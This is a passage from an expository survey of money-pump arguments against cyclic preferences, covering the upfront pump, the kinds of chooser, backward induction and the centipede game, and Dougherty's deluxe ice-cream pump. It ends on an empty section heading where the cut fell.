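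*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) disputes the betting result. It argues that people who violate Reflection are not vulnerable to a sure loss, properly understood, and that they seem vulnerable only because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of betting situations. Even if this is right, it doesn't affect the repeated-offers pump, because that pump involves no uncertainty and the candidate can see her loss directly in the decision tree.

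Skyrms's reply establishes that looking ahead gives no protection when the harmful offer will come whatever the person does. He still agreed with Maher that a rational person should weigh the drawbacks of avoiding a sure loss against the benefits, rather than avoid it in every case. He believed that he, Maher and Levi had few substantive disagreements left.

### The upfront pump

To solve the repeated-offers pump, the candidate must predict how she would choose after refusals that backward induction rules out. Critics doubt that she is justified in making such predictions. Rabinowicz said in 2001 and again in 2014 that any pump able to exploit a sophisticated chooser would have to rely on such predictions. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz overturned that view in 2020 with a pump that requires less trust in her later rationality and has only three possible choices.

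The dean now reverses the order of his offers, and the series ends when the candidate accepts an offer instead of when she refuses one. He first offers A− for A, which amounts to asking her for money for nothing. If she refuses, he offers B for A. If she refuses that too, he offers C for A. If she refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing.

At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Refusing B at the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B, and since she prefers A− to B, she pays the money and keeps her professorship.

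| Offer | If she refuses, she ends with | If she accepts, she ends with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: C for A | A | C | Accept |
| 2: B for A | C | B | Accept |
| 1: A− for A | B | A− | Accept |

She pays the dean to stop before he makes his second offer, in which she would get B in exchange for A. She prefers A to B and would refuse if no more offers were coming. But she would accept this one, because she would expect to trade A for C later if she kept A, and she prefers B to C.

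In this pump, a myopic chooser refuses the first offer because she prefers A to A−, and the second because she prefers A to B. She accepts the third, C, and leaves with a contract she prefers to her original one without paying anything. The candidate would have done better wearing Schick's blinders, so the upfront pump cannot be dismissed as a trap for people who fail to think ahead. It also gives the critic a new reply. The candidate's method of choosing does worse than myopia, so it may deserve some of the blame that the argument places on the preferences.

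The design works for a cycle of any length. Suppose the agent holds X₁ and her preferences run X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁. The exploiter first asks her to pay a little to keep X₁ and then, as long as she keeps refusing, offers X₂, X₃ and so on up to Xₙ. She would accept the last offer because she prefers Xₙ to X₁, and she would accept each earlier offer because she prefers it to the next one. She can therefore foresee that refusing to pay would leave her with X₂, so she pays to keep X₁. If one cent never reverses any of her preferences, however much money is already at stake, a long enough series with prices one cent apart will make her pay more than $1,000,000 at the first offer.

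Gustafsson later considered a reply that concerns the comparison between A− and B. The candidate might prefer A− to B in general and yet prefer B to paying for a contract that she could have kept. If she treats "A−, when I could have kept A" as a separate outcome, she can turn down the first offer without giving up any of the preferences in the cycle. Gustafsson answers that if an agent may divide outcomes as finely as she likes, no series of choices could count against her preferences, because some redescription would make them consistent. He would treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference, and he denies that it is rational to care, for its own sake, about being pumped. The candidate predicts that she will end up with B instead of A if she doesn't pay, so in his view she should already regard the chance to keep A for free as gone. This step is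 harder to accept than the rest, since she still has A at the first offer.

Another reply starts from the same prediction. If the candidate cannot make her later self turn down B and C, she could never have kept A for free, and it is unclear why failing to do so should count against her. Gustafsson grants that, given her preferences, paying is the rational choice at the first offer. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because he thinks their circular structure prevents her from keeping A for free. The case of the colleague who cares only about rank gives his view some support, since she faces the same three offers, refuses them all and keeps A. But a candidate with cyclic preferences would also keep A if she could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that decision.

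## The view that looking ahead means more than predicting later choices

The candidate who pays in the upfront pump looks ahead by predicting each of her later choices and treating it as a fact she cannot change. Some philosophers think that a prudent person instead compares whole courses of action, from the first offer to the last, and asks which is worth carrying out. If they are right, the pumps that exploit a sophisticated chooser show a fault in backward induction, and a better kind of foresight may still protect someone with cyclic preferences.

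A critic who holds this view has to explain how the candidate chooses a plan when her preferences are cyclic, and why she would stick to it later when the dean offers her something she prefers.

### Choosing from a circle

If the dean offers her any one of A, A−, B and C, the candidate will prefer another contract to whichever she picks. But Rabinowicz denies that her preferences between pairs determine which options are worth choosing from a larger set. He calls a cycle benign if the agent can find something worth choosing when all the options in it are available, and vicious if she cannot.

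One of his examples concerns a lawn. Each person who walks across it saves a little time, and no single crossing does visible damage, so one more crossing always seems better. But many crossings ruin the grass, and an untouched lawn is better than a ruined one. These preferences form a circle, yet the planner can still choose sensibly. If the hundredth crossing is the first at which the damage outweighs all the time saved, she should stop at ninety-nine, even though she prefers a hundred to ninety-nine when she compares only those two.

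Sobel (1997) argues in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* that a rational person's pairwise preferences can cycle, but her actual valuations of the options cannot. As Rabinowicz explains the idea, someone who compares A with B supposes that she will get one of those two, and this supposition can change what she expects from each. She supposes something different for each pair, so her preferences can cycle. The cycle disappears when she supposes only that she will get one of the three options, which makes every cycle benign. Sobel later saw a difficulty. As the agent settles on A, she becomes more confident that she will get it, and this confidence might make another option look better. If this happens with every option, she can never settle.

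Benign cycles are also a problem for versions of the argument without a series of offers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, examines a version in which the agent faces everything at once, and argues that it meets objections parallel to those raised against the sequential version. Such a version has to assume that preferences between pairs still hold when all the options are available, which is false in a benign cycle.

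Gustafsson borrows Thomas Schwartz's uncovered-choice rule to get a definite answer for the four contracts. The rule forbids an option X if the agent prefers some available option Y both to X and to everything she prefers X to. She may choose anything else.

| Option | She prefers it to | She prefers to it | May she choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | Yes, because she doesn't prefer C to B |
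| A− | B | A, C | No, because she prefers A both to A− and to B |
| B | C | A, A− | Yes, because she prefers neither A nor A− to C |
| C | A, A− | B | Yes, because she doesn't prefer B to A |

The rule excludes A−, the one contract that makes no sense when A is available for free, but only because she prefers C to A−. If she preferred A− to C as well as to B, as in one of Rabinowicz's variants, no option would exclude A−, because she does not prefer A to C. An earlier rule of Schwartz's allows A− even with her usual preferences. It permits any option in the smallest group such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it, and here that group contains all four contracts. Rabinowicz simply assumes that she would not pay for what she could have for nothing, which seems at least as secure as either rule.

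### The same pumps, five kinds of chooser

A naive chooser already compares whole courses of action, but she compares them afresh at each offer, so her plan to get B fails in the standard pump. At the start, her rule excludes A− because A is available. By the third offer, only B and A− are left, and the same rule requires her to take A− because she prefers it to B.

The table below shows the contract each kind of chooser ends up with. Naive, self-regulating and resolute choosers use the uncovered-choice rule. Where that rule permits several goals, the table lists every possible result.

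| Chooser | How she decides | Standard pump | Repeated-offers pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Judges each offer as if it were the only one | A− | A− | C |
| Naive | Picks a goal among the outcomes still open, and picks again at each offer | A, C or A− | B, C or A− | B or C |
| Sophisticated | Predicts her later choices by backward induction | C | A− | A− |
| Self-regulating | Avoids moves that could lead to an outcome she would not pick from the whole menu | A or C | B or C | B or C |
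| Resolute | Picks a goal once and carries out the plan | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |

The sophisticated chooser is the only one of the five who pays in the upfront pump. Even a naive chooser refuses the first offer there, because it leads straight to A− and none of her plans ends in A−. But against the persistent dean, a naive candidate who wants to keep A will refuse twice and then take C when only A and C are left. Only the resolute chooser can keep A in that pump.

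### Self-regulation

Gustafsson credits the idea of self-regulation to Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) and notes that Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden suggested something similar in 2001. A self-regulating agent first asks what she would choose if she could pick directly from the outcomes of all the plans open to her. Then, at each step, she avoids any move that could lead, through later choices she would be permitted to make, to an outcome she would not have picked, unless every available move could lead to such an outcome.

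In the upfront pump, the first trade gives the agent A−, which she would not pick from the whole menu. Refusing it leads to B or C, either of which she might have picked, so she refuses. In the standard pump, she ends with A if she draws up a new menu at each offer, and with A or C if she keeps the original one.

Self-regulation does not guarantee a good result by her own standards. After she turns down A−, she may well take B at the next offer, since she prefers B to C. She then avoids being exploited but ends up with a contract she likes less than A−, as she could have foreseen when she refused to pay.

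In his main reply, Gustafsson argues that reason requires the first trade in the upfront pump, and he thinks this argument applies to a self-regulating agent as much as to anyone else. According to Gustafsson, Ahmed answers that such an agent still escapes exploitation even if the argument shows that she is irrational. That is true, but Gustafsson calls it irrelevant because his question is whether cyclic preferences are rational, and a defence that concedes irrational choices does not help to show that they are.

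Ahmed also suggests that an agent should hold her later choices fixed and take the option whose outcome she would choose from the outcomes of all available sequences. Gustafsson objects that this restates self-regulation, and so assumes what Ahmed needs to prove. He adds that it isn't an argument against backward induction in general, since self-regulation and backward induction are compatible for an agent whose preferences conform to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

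It is hard to build a pump that exploits a self-regulating chooser. John Cantwell proposed one in which the agent first picks one of three pairs: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. The minus sign marks a small loss, and in each pair she still prefers the contract with the loss to the other one. So whichever pair she picks, she ends up with a contract she could have had without the loss by choosing a different pair. But as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out, she need not end up with a worse version of the contract she had at the outset. She might start with A and finish with C−, which she prefers to A, and it's unclear that anyone has profited at her expense.

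Gustafsson therefore designed a pump with a lottery. His version uses two chance events to decide the result, but a die roll works too. The candidate starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of getting A, B or C. Before the roll, the dean offers to make no further offers if she pays him a small sum. If she refuses, he will wait for the result and then offer her the next contract up the circle at twice the price. Two minus signs mark the double loss.

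| Roll | If she refuses every offer | If she pays before the roll | If she refuses, then trades after the roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A− | C−− |
| 3 or 4 | B | B− | A−− |
| 5 or 6 | C | C− | B−− |

She can predict that she will trade after the roll, whatever the result, provided that paying twice doesn't change her preferences. Refusing at the start therefore gives her equal chances of A−−, B−− and C−−. Paying at the start gives her the same chances of the same contracts, each with a smaller loss, so she pays, and self-regulation permits this. She would pick neither of these lotteries from the whole menu, because she prefers her original ticket to both. But she expects to lose that ticket whatever she does now, and self-regulation has an exception for this case.

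This pump needs more assumptions than the upfront pump, including the mild principle that a lottery gets worse when every prize in it gets worse and the chances stay the same. A critic can accept this principle and still hold that the candidate escapes the pump if she can decide before the roll to refuse the later trade and then stick to that decision.

### Resolute choice and wise choice

McClennen's resolute chooser surveys every outcome she could reach, picks one worth having and carries out a plan that leads to it. Suppose she faces the persistent dean and plans to make two trades and keep B. Before she starts, she prefers A− to B. In McClennen's 1990 account, adopting the plan changes this preference, so that by the time she holds B she prefers it to A− and doesn't want to trade. Rabinowicz pointed out that she could also get B by refusing the second offer and accepting it when the dean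 repeats it. Her preference for B alone therefore cannot explain why she follows her plan. She must also care about getting B in the way she planned. McClennen later considered whether adopting a plan makes it impossible to depart from it, or whether a second-order preference for steadfastness keeps her to it. In 1997 he admitted that he did not yet have an account that fully satisfied him.

In 1995 Rabinowicz proposed a compromise he calls wise choice. A wise chooser considers only the plans she expects she would carry out if she adopted them, and picks the one with the best outcome. Unlike a sophisticated chooser, who assumes that her resolutions will make no difference, she has to judge whether they will. How much wise choice helps depends on her self-control, and most people have more of it over short periods than over long ones. If the dean makes all three offers in one afternoon, a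 wise candidate may trust herself to refuse them all and keep A. If he spreads them over three years, she may expect her resolution to fade, and then she reasons like a sophisticated chooser and pays him at the start.

Rabinowicz values self-control but denies that reason requires it, and he compares a person at different times to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the couple owns a piano. The wife prefers a boat to the piano and the piano to a caravan, while the husband prefers the caravan to the boat. The wife gives a trader the piano for a boat, the husband gives him the boat for a caravan, and the wife gives him the caravan for the piano. The trader charges for every swap, so the couple has paid to get the piano back, though neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has made a foolish trade.

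The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the couple lose money by disagreeing about caravans and boats, while the candidate has the same preferences at every offer. When she plans to keep A, she already prefers C to A. Gustafsson makes this point against Brian Hedden, who compared the victim of a money pump to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for himself and both do badly. Those players want different things, and one would expect a single person with constant preferences, who remembers what she has done so far, to do better.

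### Whether the past should count

Resolute and sophisticated choosers disagree about decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent's choice should depend only on what she can still reach. Critics complain that this principle makes her disregard her past. At the third offer of the standard pump, an agent who remembers that she used to have A might refuse to buy it back, but separability gives her no reason to refuse.

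Gustafsson replies that the chance to keep A for free is by then a sunk cost. He thinks it is irrational to pay for something you can still keep for free, but not irrational to pay once that chance has passed. For example, a traveller who has left her charger at home may sensibly buy another at the airport, even though she could have packed the old one for free. In his survey of resolute choice, he asks how a plan could properly make an agent stick to a course she would otherwise abandon, and finds no good answer.

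She might follow the plan against her own preference. But her preference already reflects everything she cares about, so it is hard to see what reason she would have to follow the plan. Its defenders say that she did better by adopting it than she would have without it. Gustafsson grants that this may have been a good reason at the start. At the last offer of the upfront pump, though, she is choosing between A and C, no longer between having a plan and having none, and she prefers C.

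McClennen originally suggested that the plan changes her preferences. This is consistent with separability, but she then no longer has the cyclic preferences that the critic wanted to defend. If the plan instead removes her power to deviate, she resembles Odysseus, who had his men tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Gustafsson objects that tying oneself to the mast is a further option, absent from the original series of offers. If we add it, we can also attach a cost high enough to make her reject it. Rabinowicz disagrees with treating resolute choice in general this way. He says that a resolute person, unlike a robot, decides again at every offer whether to go on, so her resolution adds no new branch to the decision tree.

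She might also care about her history for its own sake. She may prefer C to A but prefer keeping A as planned to taking C in breach of her plan. Her choices then still formally satisfy separability, because her history is part of each outcome. McClennen's preference for steadfastness is much the same if we count it among the things she cares about. Gustafsson answers that having made a decision is no reason to stick to it when the reasons behind it have gone.

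The best case for taking the past into account when choosing comes from Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin favours Abigail. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, even though the toss is over and neither child has the treat yet. Her preference seems quite reasonable. Gustafsson agrees, but he thinks fairness explains it. Abigail getting the treat by winning a fair toss is a different outcome from her mother simply choosing her, and a rational person may care about the difference.

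So both sides can include some history in the description of an outcome, but they disagree about which parts belong there. In an exchange under the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings*, one participant proposes that preferences should range over whole histories of the world, and another objects that money pumps and Dutch books spread over time would then make no sense. A critic might welcome that result, but he would still have to explain why the candidate can reasonably care that she once could have kept A, when the traveller at the airport would be silly to go without a charger for the same reason.

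### What people do

Experiments can show that cyclic preferences are not just a philosopher's invention. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries over which people's preferences might cycle. They drew on the fact that one lottery can be likely to beat a second, the second likely to beat a third, and the third likely to beat the first. For example, take three tickets with equally likely prizes:

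- First ticket: $2, $4 or $9
- Second ticket: $1, $6 or $8
- Third ticket: $3, $5 or $7

If the draws are independent, the first ticket beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. A person who always prefers the ticket more likely to win therefore has cyclic preferences. When all three tickets are available, the first and the second each have ten chances in 27 of paying the most, and the third has seven. She can therefore reject the third ticket when choosing among all three while preferring it to the first when those are the only two options, so her cycle is benign.

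Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles can be the most common pattern, even after considering whether people with transitive preferences might choose somewhat randomly. They also looked for inconsistencies between choices from smaller and larger menus. They studied which preferences people have, and did not classify people as naive, sophisticated or resolute choosers.

It would be difficult to identify someone's type from a single pump. Someone who ends the standard pump with C could belong to any of the five types except the myopic. Paying in the upfront pump would suggest sophisticated choice, and keeping A against a persistent dean would suggest resolute choice, but only if the experimenter already knew that the person's preferences were cyclic and stayed the same throughout. Someone who had come to prefer A to everything else would behave the same way as someone who kept to a plan.

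Gustafsson discusses only one finding about actual pumping, a 2016 report by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig that people do not let anyone pump them continuously. The finding does not trouble Gustafsson, because people who escape by revising their preferences seem to have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument. If they instead kept their cyclic preferences and escaped by sticking to a plan, the finding would fit McClennen's view better. Even then, it would show only that people can refuse a last offer they would like to accept, and Gustafsson could still ask what reason they had to refuse it.

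## Whether an agent can rely on her own later rationality

A sophisticated candidate relies on predictions of her later choices rather than on resolutions. Before she answers the dean's first offer, she works out what she would do at all the others, including offers he will never make if she chooses correctly. In the upfront pump, she pays at once because she expects that she would take B at the second offer. But she would get the second offer only if she had refused to pay, which by her own reasoning would have been a mistake. Having made one mistake, she may well make another, so it is unclear why she should expect to choose sensibly after that.

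### The complaint against backward induction

Ken Binmore raised this difficulty in 1987, and Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden published versions of it over the next two years. Much of the debate concerns games between two players, such as Robert Rosenthal's centipede game. In a simple version, two players start with $1 each and take turns, for at most a hundred turns. On each turn, a player can either end the game, so that both keep what they have, or pass, which costs her $1 and gives the other player $2. If both players always passed, each would leave with $51. But passing at the hundredth turn only loses the player a dollar, so a rational player would end the game there. The player at the ninety-ninth turn can foresee this, so he would end it too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first turn. The first player therefore ends the game immediately, and both leave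 with $1.

If she passes anyway, she has chosen irrationally according to backward induction. Her opponent must then predict whether she will end the game at her next turn, as a rational player would, or pass again. If he expects her to pass again, he should pass too. And if she foresaw that he would expect this, her first pass was clever.

In *Grappling With the Centipede*, Rabinowicz presents the complaint that backward induction depends on two expectations that seem unreasonable. Every player must expect everyone to choose rationally at any point the game could reach, and must expect this confidence to last whatever happens, even after moves that no rational player would make.

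In a money pump, the agent is the only player, so the question is whether she can trust herself. She has to assume that even after making a choice that backward induction forbids, she would choose rationally and would still trust herself to do so. Either assumption could fail without the other. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz mention that irrational choices might corrupt her and become a bad habit. Even if they did not, she might reasonably suspect that they had.

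Binmore believes that most theorists now accept his main claim, that rational players would not necessarily keep following backward induction after someone has departed from it. He reports that Robert Aumann has defended backward induction with a formal proof, which assumes that the players have common knowledge of their rationality before the game starts. How much the complaint matters varies from one money pump to another, depending on which of the candidate's predictions concern choices she could face only after a lapse.

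### Pumps that a refusal ends

In the standard pump, backward induction implies that the candidate should take C and refuse B. She would get the third offer, A− for B, only if she had irrationally accepted B at the second. Rabinowicz argues that the complaint therefore doesn't undermine backward induction here. At the first two offers she has not yet chosen irrationally, and at the third she has no later choices to predict, so she doesn't need to rely on her own later rationality.

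At the second offer, she still has to predict what she would do at the third. Suppose she thinks that if she were foolish enough to take B, she would also be foolish enough to keep it. Then taking B would leave her with B, which she prefers to C, so taking it would not be foolish. But then she would reach the third offer without a lapse, which removes her reason to expect a blunder there. At most, her doubt could make her more cautious at the start. If she thinks that taking C would be a lapse and that others would follow, she will keep A. Whether she ends with C or A, she has not bought her own contract back from the dean.

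The candidate needs more trust in her later rationality when the pump is longer. Suppose the dean announces two full rounds, or six offers. By backward induction, she should refuse the first offer, because taking C would lead to B. Taking C would therefore be a lapse. At the second offer, she should take B only if she trusts herself to refuse A− at the third. If the lapse leads her to expect that, once she has B, she would accept everything the dean offers, she will keep C. But if she would keep C, she should take it at the first offer, since she prefers it to A. Taking C would then not be a lapse, so she would lose her original reason for self-doubt, and it is hard to say what she ought to expect.

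This is a problem for defenders of the foresight objection as well as their opponents, because the defenders use backward induction to show where the candidate stops. But it does more to undermine that calculation than to put her money at risk. Rabinowicz's proof that she never ends up worse off than she started requires her predictions to be correct, and it holds even if she correctly predicts a foolish choice. If she can't predict anything, she can still refuse the first offer and keep A for certain.

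Rabinowicz has an answer for pumps that are not too long. If the candidate begins with a firm conviction that she follows backward induction, a few lapses may not shake it, because she can explain them away as isolated mistakes. In the six-offer pump, she would have to explain away at most two lapses before the fifth offer, the last at which she has anything left to predict, and this seems manageable. In a pump of twenty rounds, the maximum rises to twenty-nine, and by then she could hardly still call them isolated.

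### After a refusal in the repeated-offers pump

The complaint has more force when the dean repeats his offers. By backward induction, the candidate should then accept every time, so refusing at the first stage is already a lapse, and she still has two choices to make. Whether she should take C when the dean repeats the offer depends on what she would do at the last stage. If she trusts herself completely, she should take it. But if she expects to take B at the last stage if she has C, and to keep A if she doesn't, she is choosing between B and A, and she should refuse.

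Dougherty presents this as a correction to Rabinowicz, who wrote that only the final choice lies off the path that backward induction prescribes. Rabinowicz made that remark about the standard pump, for which it is true, before introducing the repeated-offers pump. But Dougherty is right that the remark doesn't hold for the repeated-offers pump, where the candidate could face the second-stage choice after a refusal only by lapsing, and that choice isn't her last.

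Dougherty reports Rabinowicz's reply that repeated lapses are what tend to undermine trust, and that the agent could have evidence of these only at the third stage. After one refusal, she can still tell herself that it was an isolated mistake. Dougherty answers that this depends on the person. Someone whose confidence was already weak, or who has reason to think that one such mistake is usually followed by others, might lose faith in herself after one refusal. If the argument relies on Rabinowicz's reply, it does not apply to such a person.

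Dougherty also states the complaint more simply. At the outset, the candidate must predict that she would take C at the third stage even after refusing it twice. But two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence. She might think it more likely that someone who had refused twice was partly disposed to choose irrationally, in which case she can't count on taking C the third time. In this version, she needs the doubtful prediction before she has done anything, so it doesn't help to say that her last choice requires no trust. Rabinowicz told Dougherty that he considers the traditional version more serious, but Dougherty finds the two equally serious.

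If the candidate expected to refuse C a third time, she would refuse at every stage and keep A. Since she prefers A to both B and A−, her first two refusals would be rational. But then she would reach the third stage without having lapsed, and two earlier lapses were her only reason for expecting a third refusal. Her doubt about her later rationality therefore undermines itself, as it did in the standard pump. A critic of the repeated-offers pump needs an expectation of later mistakes that does not make the earlier choices rational.

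### Mistakes that confirm themselves

Gustafsson describes a case in which the candidate foresees making some irrational choices, so that accepting the first offer would leave her with C and refusing it would leave her with B. A single irrational choice is enough to produce these outcomes, though there are other ways to fill in the details. Suppose she expects that if she took C at the first stage and refused B at the second, she would refuse B again at the third, even though she prefers B to C and no more offers would follow.

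| Stage | Her choices so far | The offer | What she expects to do | She ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accepted, accepted | A− for B | Accept | A− |
| 3 | Accepted, refused | B for C | Refuse, by mistake | C |
| 2 | Accepted | B for C | Refuse, because she prefers C to A− | C |
| 2 | Refused | C for A | Accept, then take B | B |
| 1 | None | C for A | Refuse, because she prefers B to C | B |

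Given these expectations, it is rational for her to refuse the first offer and irrational to accept it. She would therefore make the mistake she foresees only after an irrational choice, and critics of backward induction say that she may stop trusting herself after such a choice. Her expectation is consistent with everything she does. To rule out this expectation, a defender of the pump would have to claim that a rational agent must trust her later rationality even after she has chosen irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

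The dean doesn't exploit this candidate, because the candidate never pays for the contract she came with. But she doesn't do well, because she ends up with B, and she prefers A and even A− to B.

*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999), a paper about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suggests that the players need not believe they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they don't believe they will be irrational. If the candidate had to meet this modest condition at every offer, Gustafsson's example would fail, since it requires her to expect a definite mistake. But a critic can ask why she should have to meet it after a lapse, which gives her some evidence that she makes mistakes.

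### Why the upfront pump needs less trust

In 2020, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided this dispute by choosing a different kind of problem. A sequence of choices is BI-terminating if, at every choice, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the sequence. The centipede game has this property because backward induction prescribes that each player end the game on her turn. The standard pump lacks it because taking C leads to another offer. The repeated-offers pump also lacks it. The upfront pump is BI-terminating because backward induction prescribes accepting every offer, and the first acceptance ends the series.

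In a BI-terminating problem, the agent can reach every choice after the first only through a lapse in rationality. This helps, even though it seems to give more cause for worry, because one can assume that the supposed lapse is rational and show that this leads to a contradiction. On that assumption, she would have no reason to lose trust in herself.

Similar reasoning appeared earlier in work on the centipede game. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, shows that the first player ends the game immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at the turns they reach. He assumes nothing about the turns they don't reach. Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, also argue that backward induction is valid in this game, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz adapt their proof. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive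 preferrers*, built a BI-terminating problem for an agent with cyclic preferences, in which she missed a gain but paid nothing.

The proof for the upfront pump makes two assumptions about the candidate's rationality, both limited to offers she can reach without making an irrational choice. She chooses rationally at any such offer, and she trusts herself to do so at any later one. As before, she knows the whole series, her preferences stay fixed, and she judges each choice by what she can still reach from it. The dean offers her A−, then B, then C.

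Gustafsson's proof is by contradiction. Suppose she could refuse both A− and B without being irrational. She would then reach the third offer still rational, and would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer, she would know that refusing B would leave her with C. Since she prefers B to C, refusing B would be irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so at least one of the refusals must be irrational.

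Now suppose that it is rational to refuse A−. Then the irrational refusal must be the refusal of B. She would reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so she would choose rationally there and take B. She can foresee this at the first offer. Refusing A− would leave her with B, and she prefers A− to B, so refusing A− would be irrational. This is another contradiction, so refusing to pay is irrational.

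Paying might also be irrational, in which case she would act irrationally whatever she did. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that she may well expect to take B if she refuses, and that with this expectation it is obviously rational to pay. Gustafsson relies on the general principle that if it is irrational for her to refuse, she is rationally required to pay.

The proof leaves open what she would do if she refused the first offer by mistake. She might blunder at the next two offers as well and end up with the full professorship. But she can't use this possibility as a reason to refuse. If she expected to keep A by refusing, it would be rational to refuse, since she prefers A to A−. She would then reach the second offer without a lapse and choose rationally there, so she would no longer have grounds to expect a blunder. The upfront pump differs in this respect from Gustafsson's example for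 the repeated-offers pump, where the expected blunder makes the choice that leads to it irrational, so the expectation supports itself.

An agent might have other grounds for doubting her later rationality. If she knows that she is absent-minded and often turns down offers by accident, she may expect to keep A however rational her earlier choices are, and it may then make sense for her not to pay. The proof doesn't cover her, because it assumes that she trusts herself to choose rationally later as long as she has done so up to then. But this does little to help defend cyclic preferences, since her absent-mindedness is what protects her from the money pump.

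The same method works for longer versions of the upfront pump. For the version that costs the agent more than a million dollars, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz suggest an induction on the number of offers, because the tree is so large.

### Why the proof fails for repeated offers

One can try to show in the same way that the candidate must accept the first of the dean's repeated offers. Suppose it is rational to refuse C at the first stage. She then reaches the second stage still trusting her own later rationality. Taking C there can't be irrational, because it guarantees her at least C and may get her B, whereas if refusing again were rational, it would leave her with C at the end. She therefore takes C and, having made no mistake, trades it for B at the third stage. So if refusing the first offer is rational, it leads to B.

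To derive a contradiction, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to something the agent prefers to B. If she fully trusts herself to choose rationally later, it leads to A−. But if we suppose that refusing is rational, accepting may be irrational, and the assumptions don't determine how she would choose after an irrational choice. She might end up with C, and since she prefers B to C, refusing makes sense and no contradiction follows. Gustafsson's example describes this situation.

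The weaker assumptions can be enough even when a problem is not BI-terminating. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that these assumptions also suffice for Skyrms's bets against someone who violates conditionalization. In that case, if we suppose that some other move is rational, we can show that the agent would prefer the move backward induction prescribes, whatever she did afterwards. We can't show this for the repeated-offers pump, because a first acceptance could lead to C.

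Even under the weaker assumptions, a rational candidate facing the repeated-offers pump ends with either A− or B, and she prefers A to both. If it is rational to accept the first offer, the reasoning that led to B in the other case now leads to A−. At the second stage she holds C. Taking B guarantees her at least B and may get her A−, while refusing could rationally lead only to B, so she takes B and then A−. If she doubts what she would do after a lapse, she may avoid paying the dean, but she does not keep her professorship.

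### One pint of each

Before anyone had described the upfront pump, Dougherty looked for a pump that would work without any predictions. In his deluxe money pump, a customer of Mr Whippee owns a pint of vanilla, a pint of strawberry and a pint of chocolate. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. Mr Whippee offers her three trades, each available whether or not she accepts the others: a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry, a pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate, and a pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla. If she accepts all three, she has one pint of each flavour, as before, but less money.

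Since she starts with all three flavours, she can make any trade without having made the others. The table shows how accepting the first trade would affect her, depending on how she responds to the other two. V, S and C stand for pints of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate.

| What she does later | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 V, 1 S, 1 C, less money | 2 V, 1 C |
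| Accepts the second, refuses the third | 1 S, 2 C, less money | 1 V, 2 C |
| Refuses the second, accepts the third | 1 V, 2 S, less money | 2 V, 1 S |
| Refuses both | 2 S, 1 C, less money | 1 V, 1 S, 1 C |

In every row, accepting means she ends up with an extra pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and some money. She prefers the strawberry, even at that price. So she does better by accepting, whatever she does later, and doesn't need to predict how rational she will be. The same argument applies to the second trade, which always gives her chocolate in place of strawberry, and to the third, which always gives her vanilla in place of chocolate. She accepts all three, although she can see from the start that together they cost her money and gain her nothing.

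The argument makes the strong assumption that her preference between two flavours does not depend on how much ice cream she has. In the last row, for example, she has to prefer two pints of strawberry and one of chocolate to one pint of each flavour, even though the variety would cost her nothing. Many people who like strawberry better than vanilla would rather have the variety. Dougherty describes Smith, whose preferences cycle when he has a single pint but are transitive once he has at least two, so the deluxe pump cannot exploit him. Dougherty sees no way to extend the argument to Smith and finds this unsatisfying, because Smith's preferences still seem irrational. The argument also fails for indivisible options that a person can hold only one at a time. The dean's candidate, for example, cannot hold three contracts at once and trade them one by one.

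Dougherty must also assume that none of the customer's choices influences the others. Suppose that accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the other two, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them. She would then end up with her original three pints either way, but with less money if she accepted, so she should refuse. Comparing the two columns row by row would mislead her, because her first choice would also determine the row.

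To exclude such cases, Dougherty supposes that the agent's choices don't change her preferences and that she always chooses solely on the basis of those preferences, whether she reasons well or badly. He considers these assumptions less controversial than trusting one's rationality after a lapse, but he offers his argument as a complement to Rabinowicz's. He concludes that someone can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences if either backward induction or this kind of dominance reasoning is legitimate.

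Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that even Dougherty's two conditions are enough. A choice can leave the customer's preferences unchanged and still make her less rational, and an irrational person might turn down a trade just because she prefers to accept it. Her decision would still depend only on her preferences, as Dougherty requires. A customer who refused the strawberry for this reason might also refuse the chocolate and the vanilla, and she would end up with the three pints and all her money.

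## Whether refusing a fair trade is itself a cost

A customer who refuses all three of Mr Whippee's trades keeps her ice cream and her money, but misses three swaps she wanted. Similarly, the candidate in the standard pump refuses B although she prefers it to C. Defenders of the foresight objection say that she stops before she loses anything, but whether they are right depends on whether missing a trade she wanted counts as a loss.

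### Missed trades, shortfalls and exploitation

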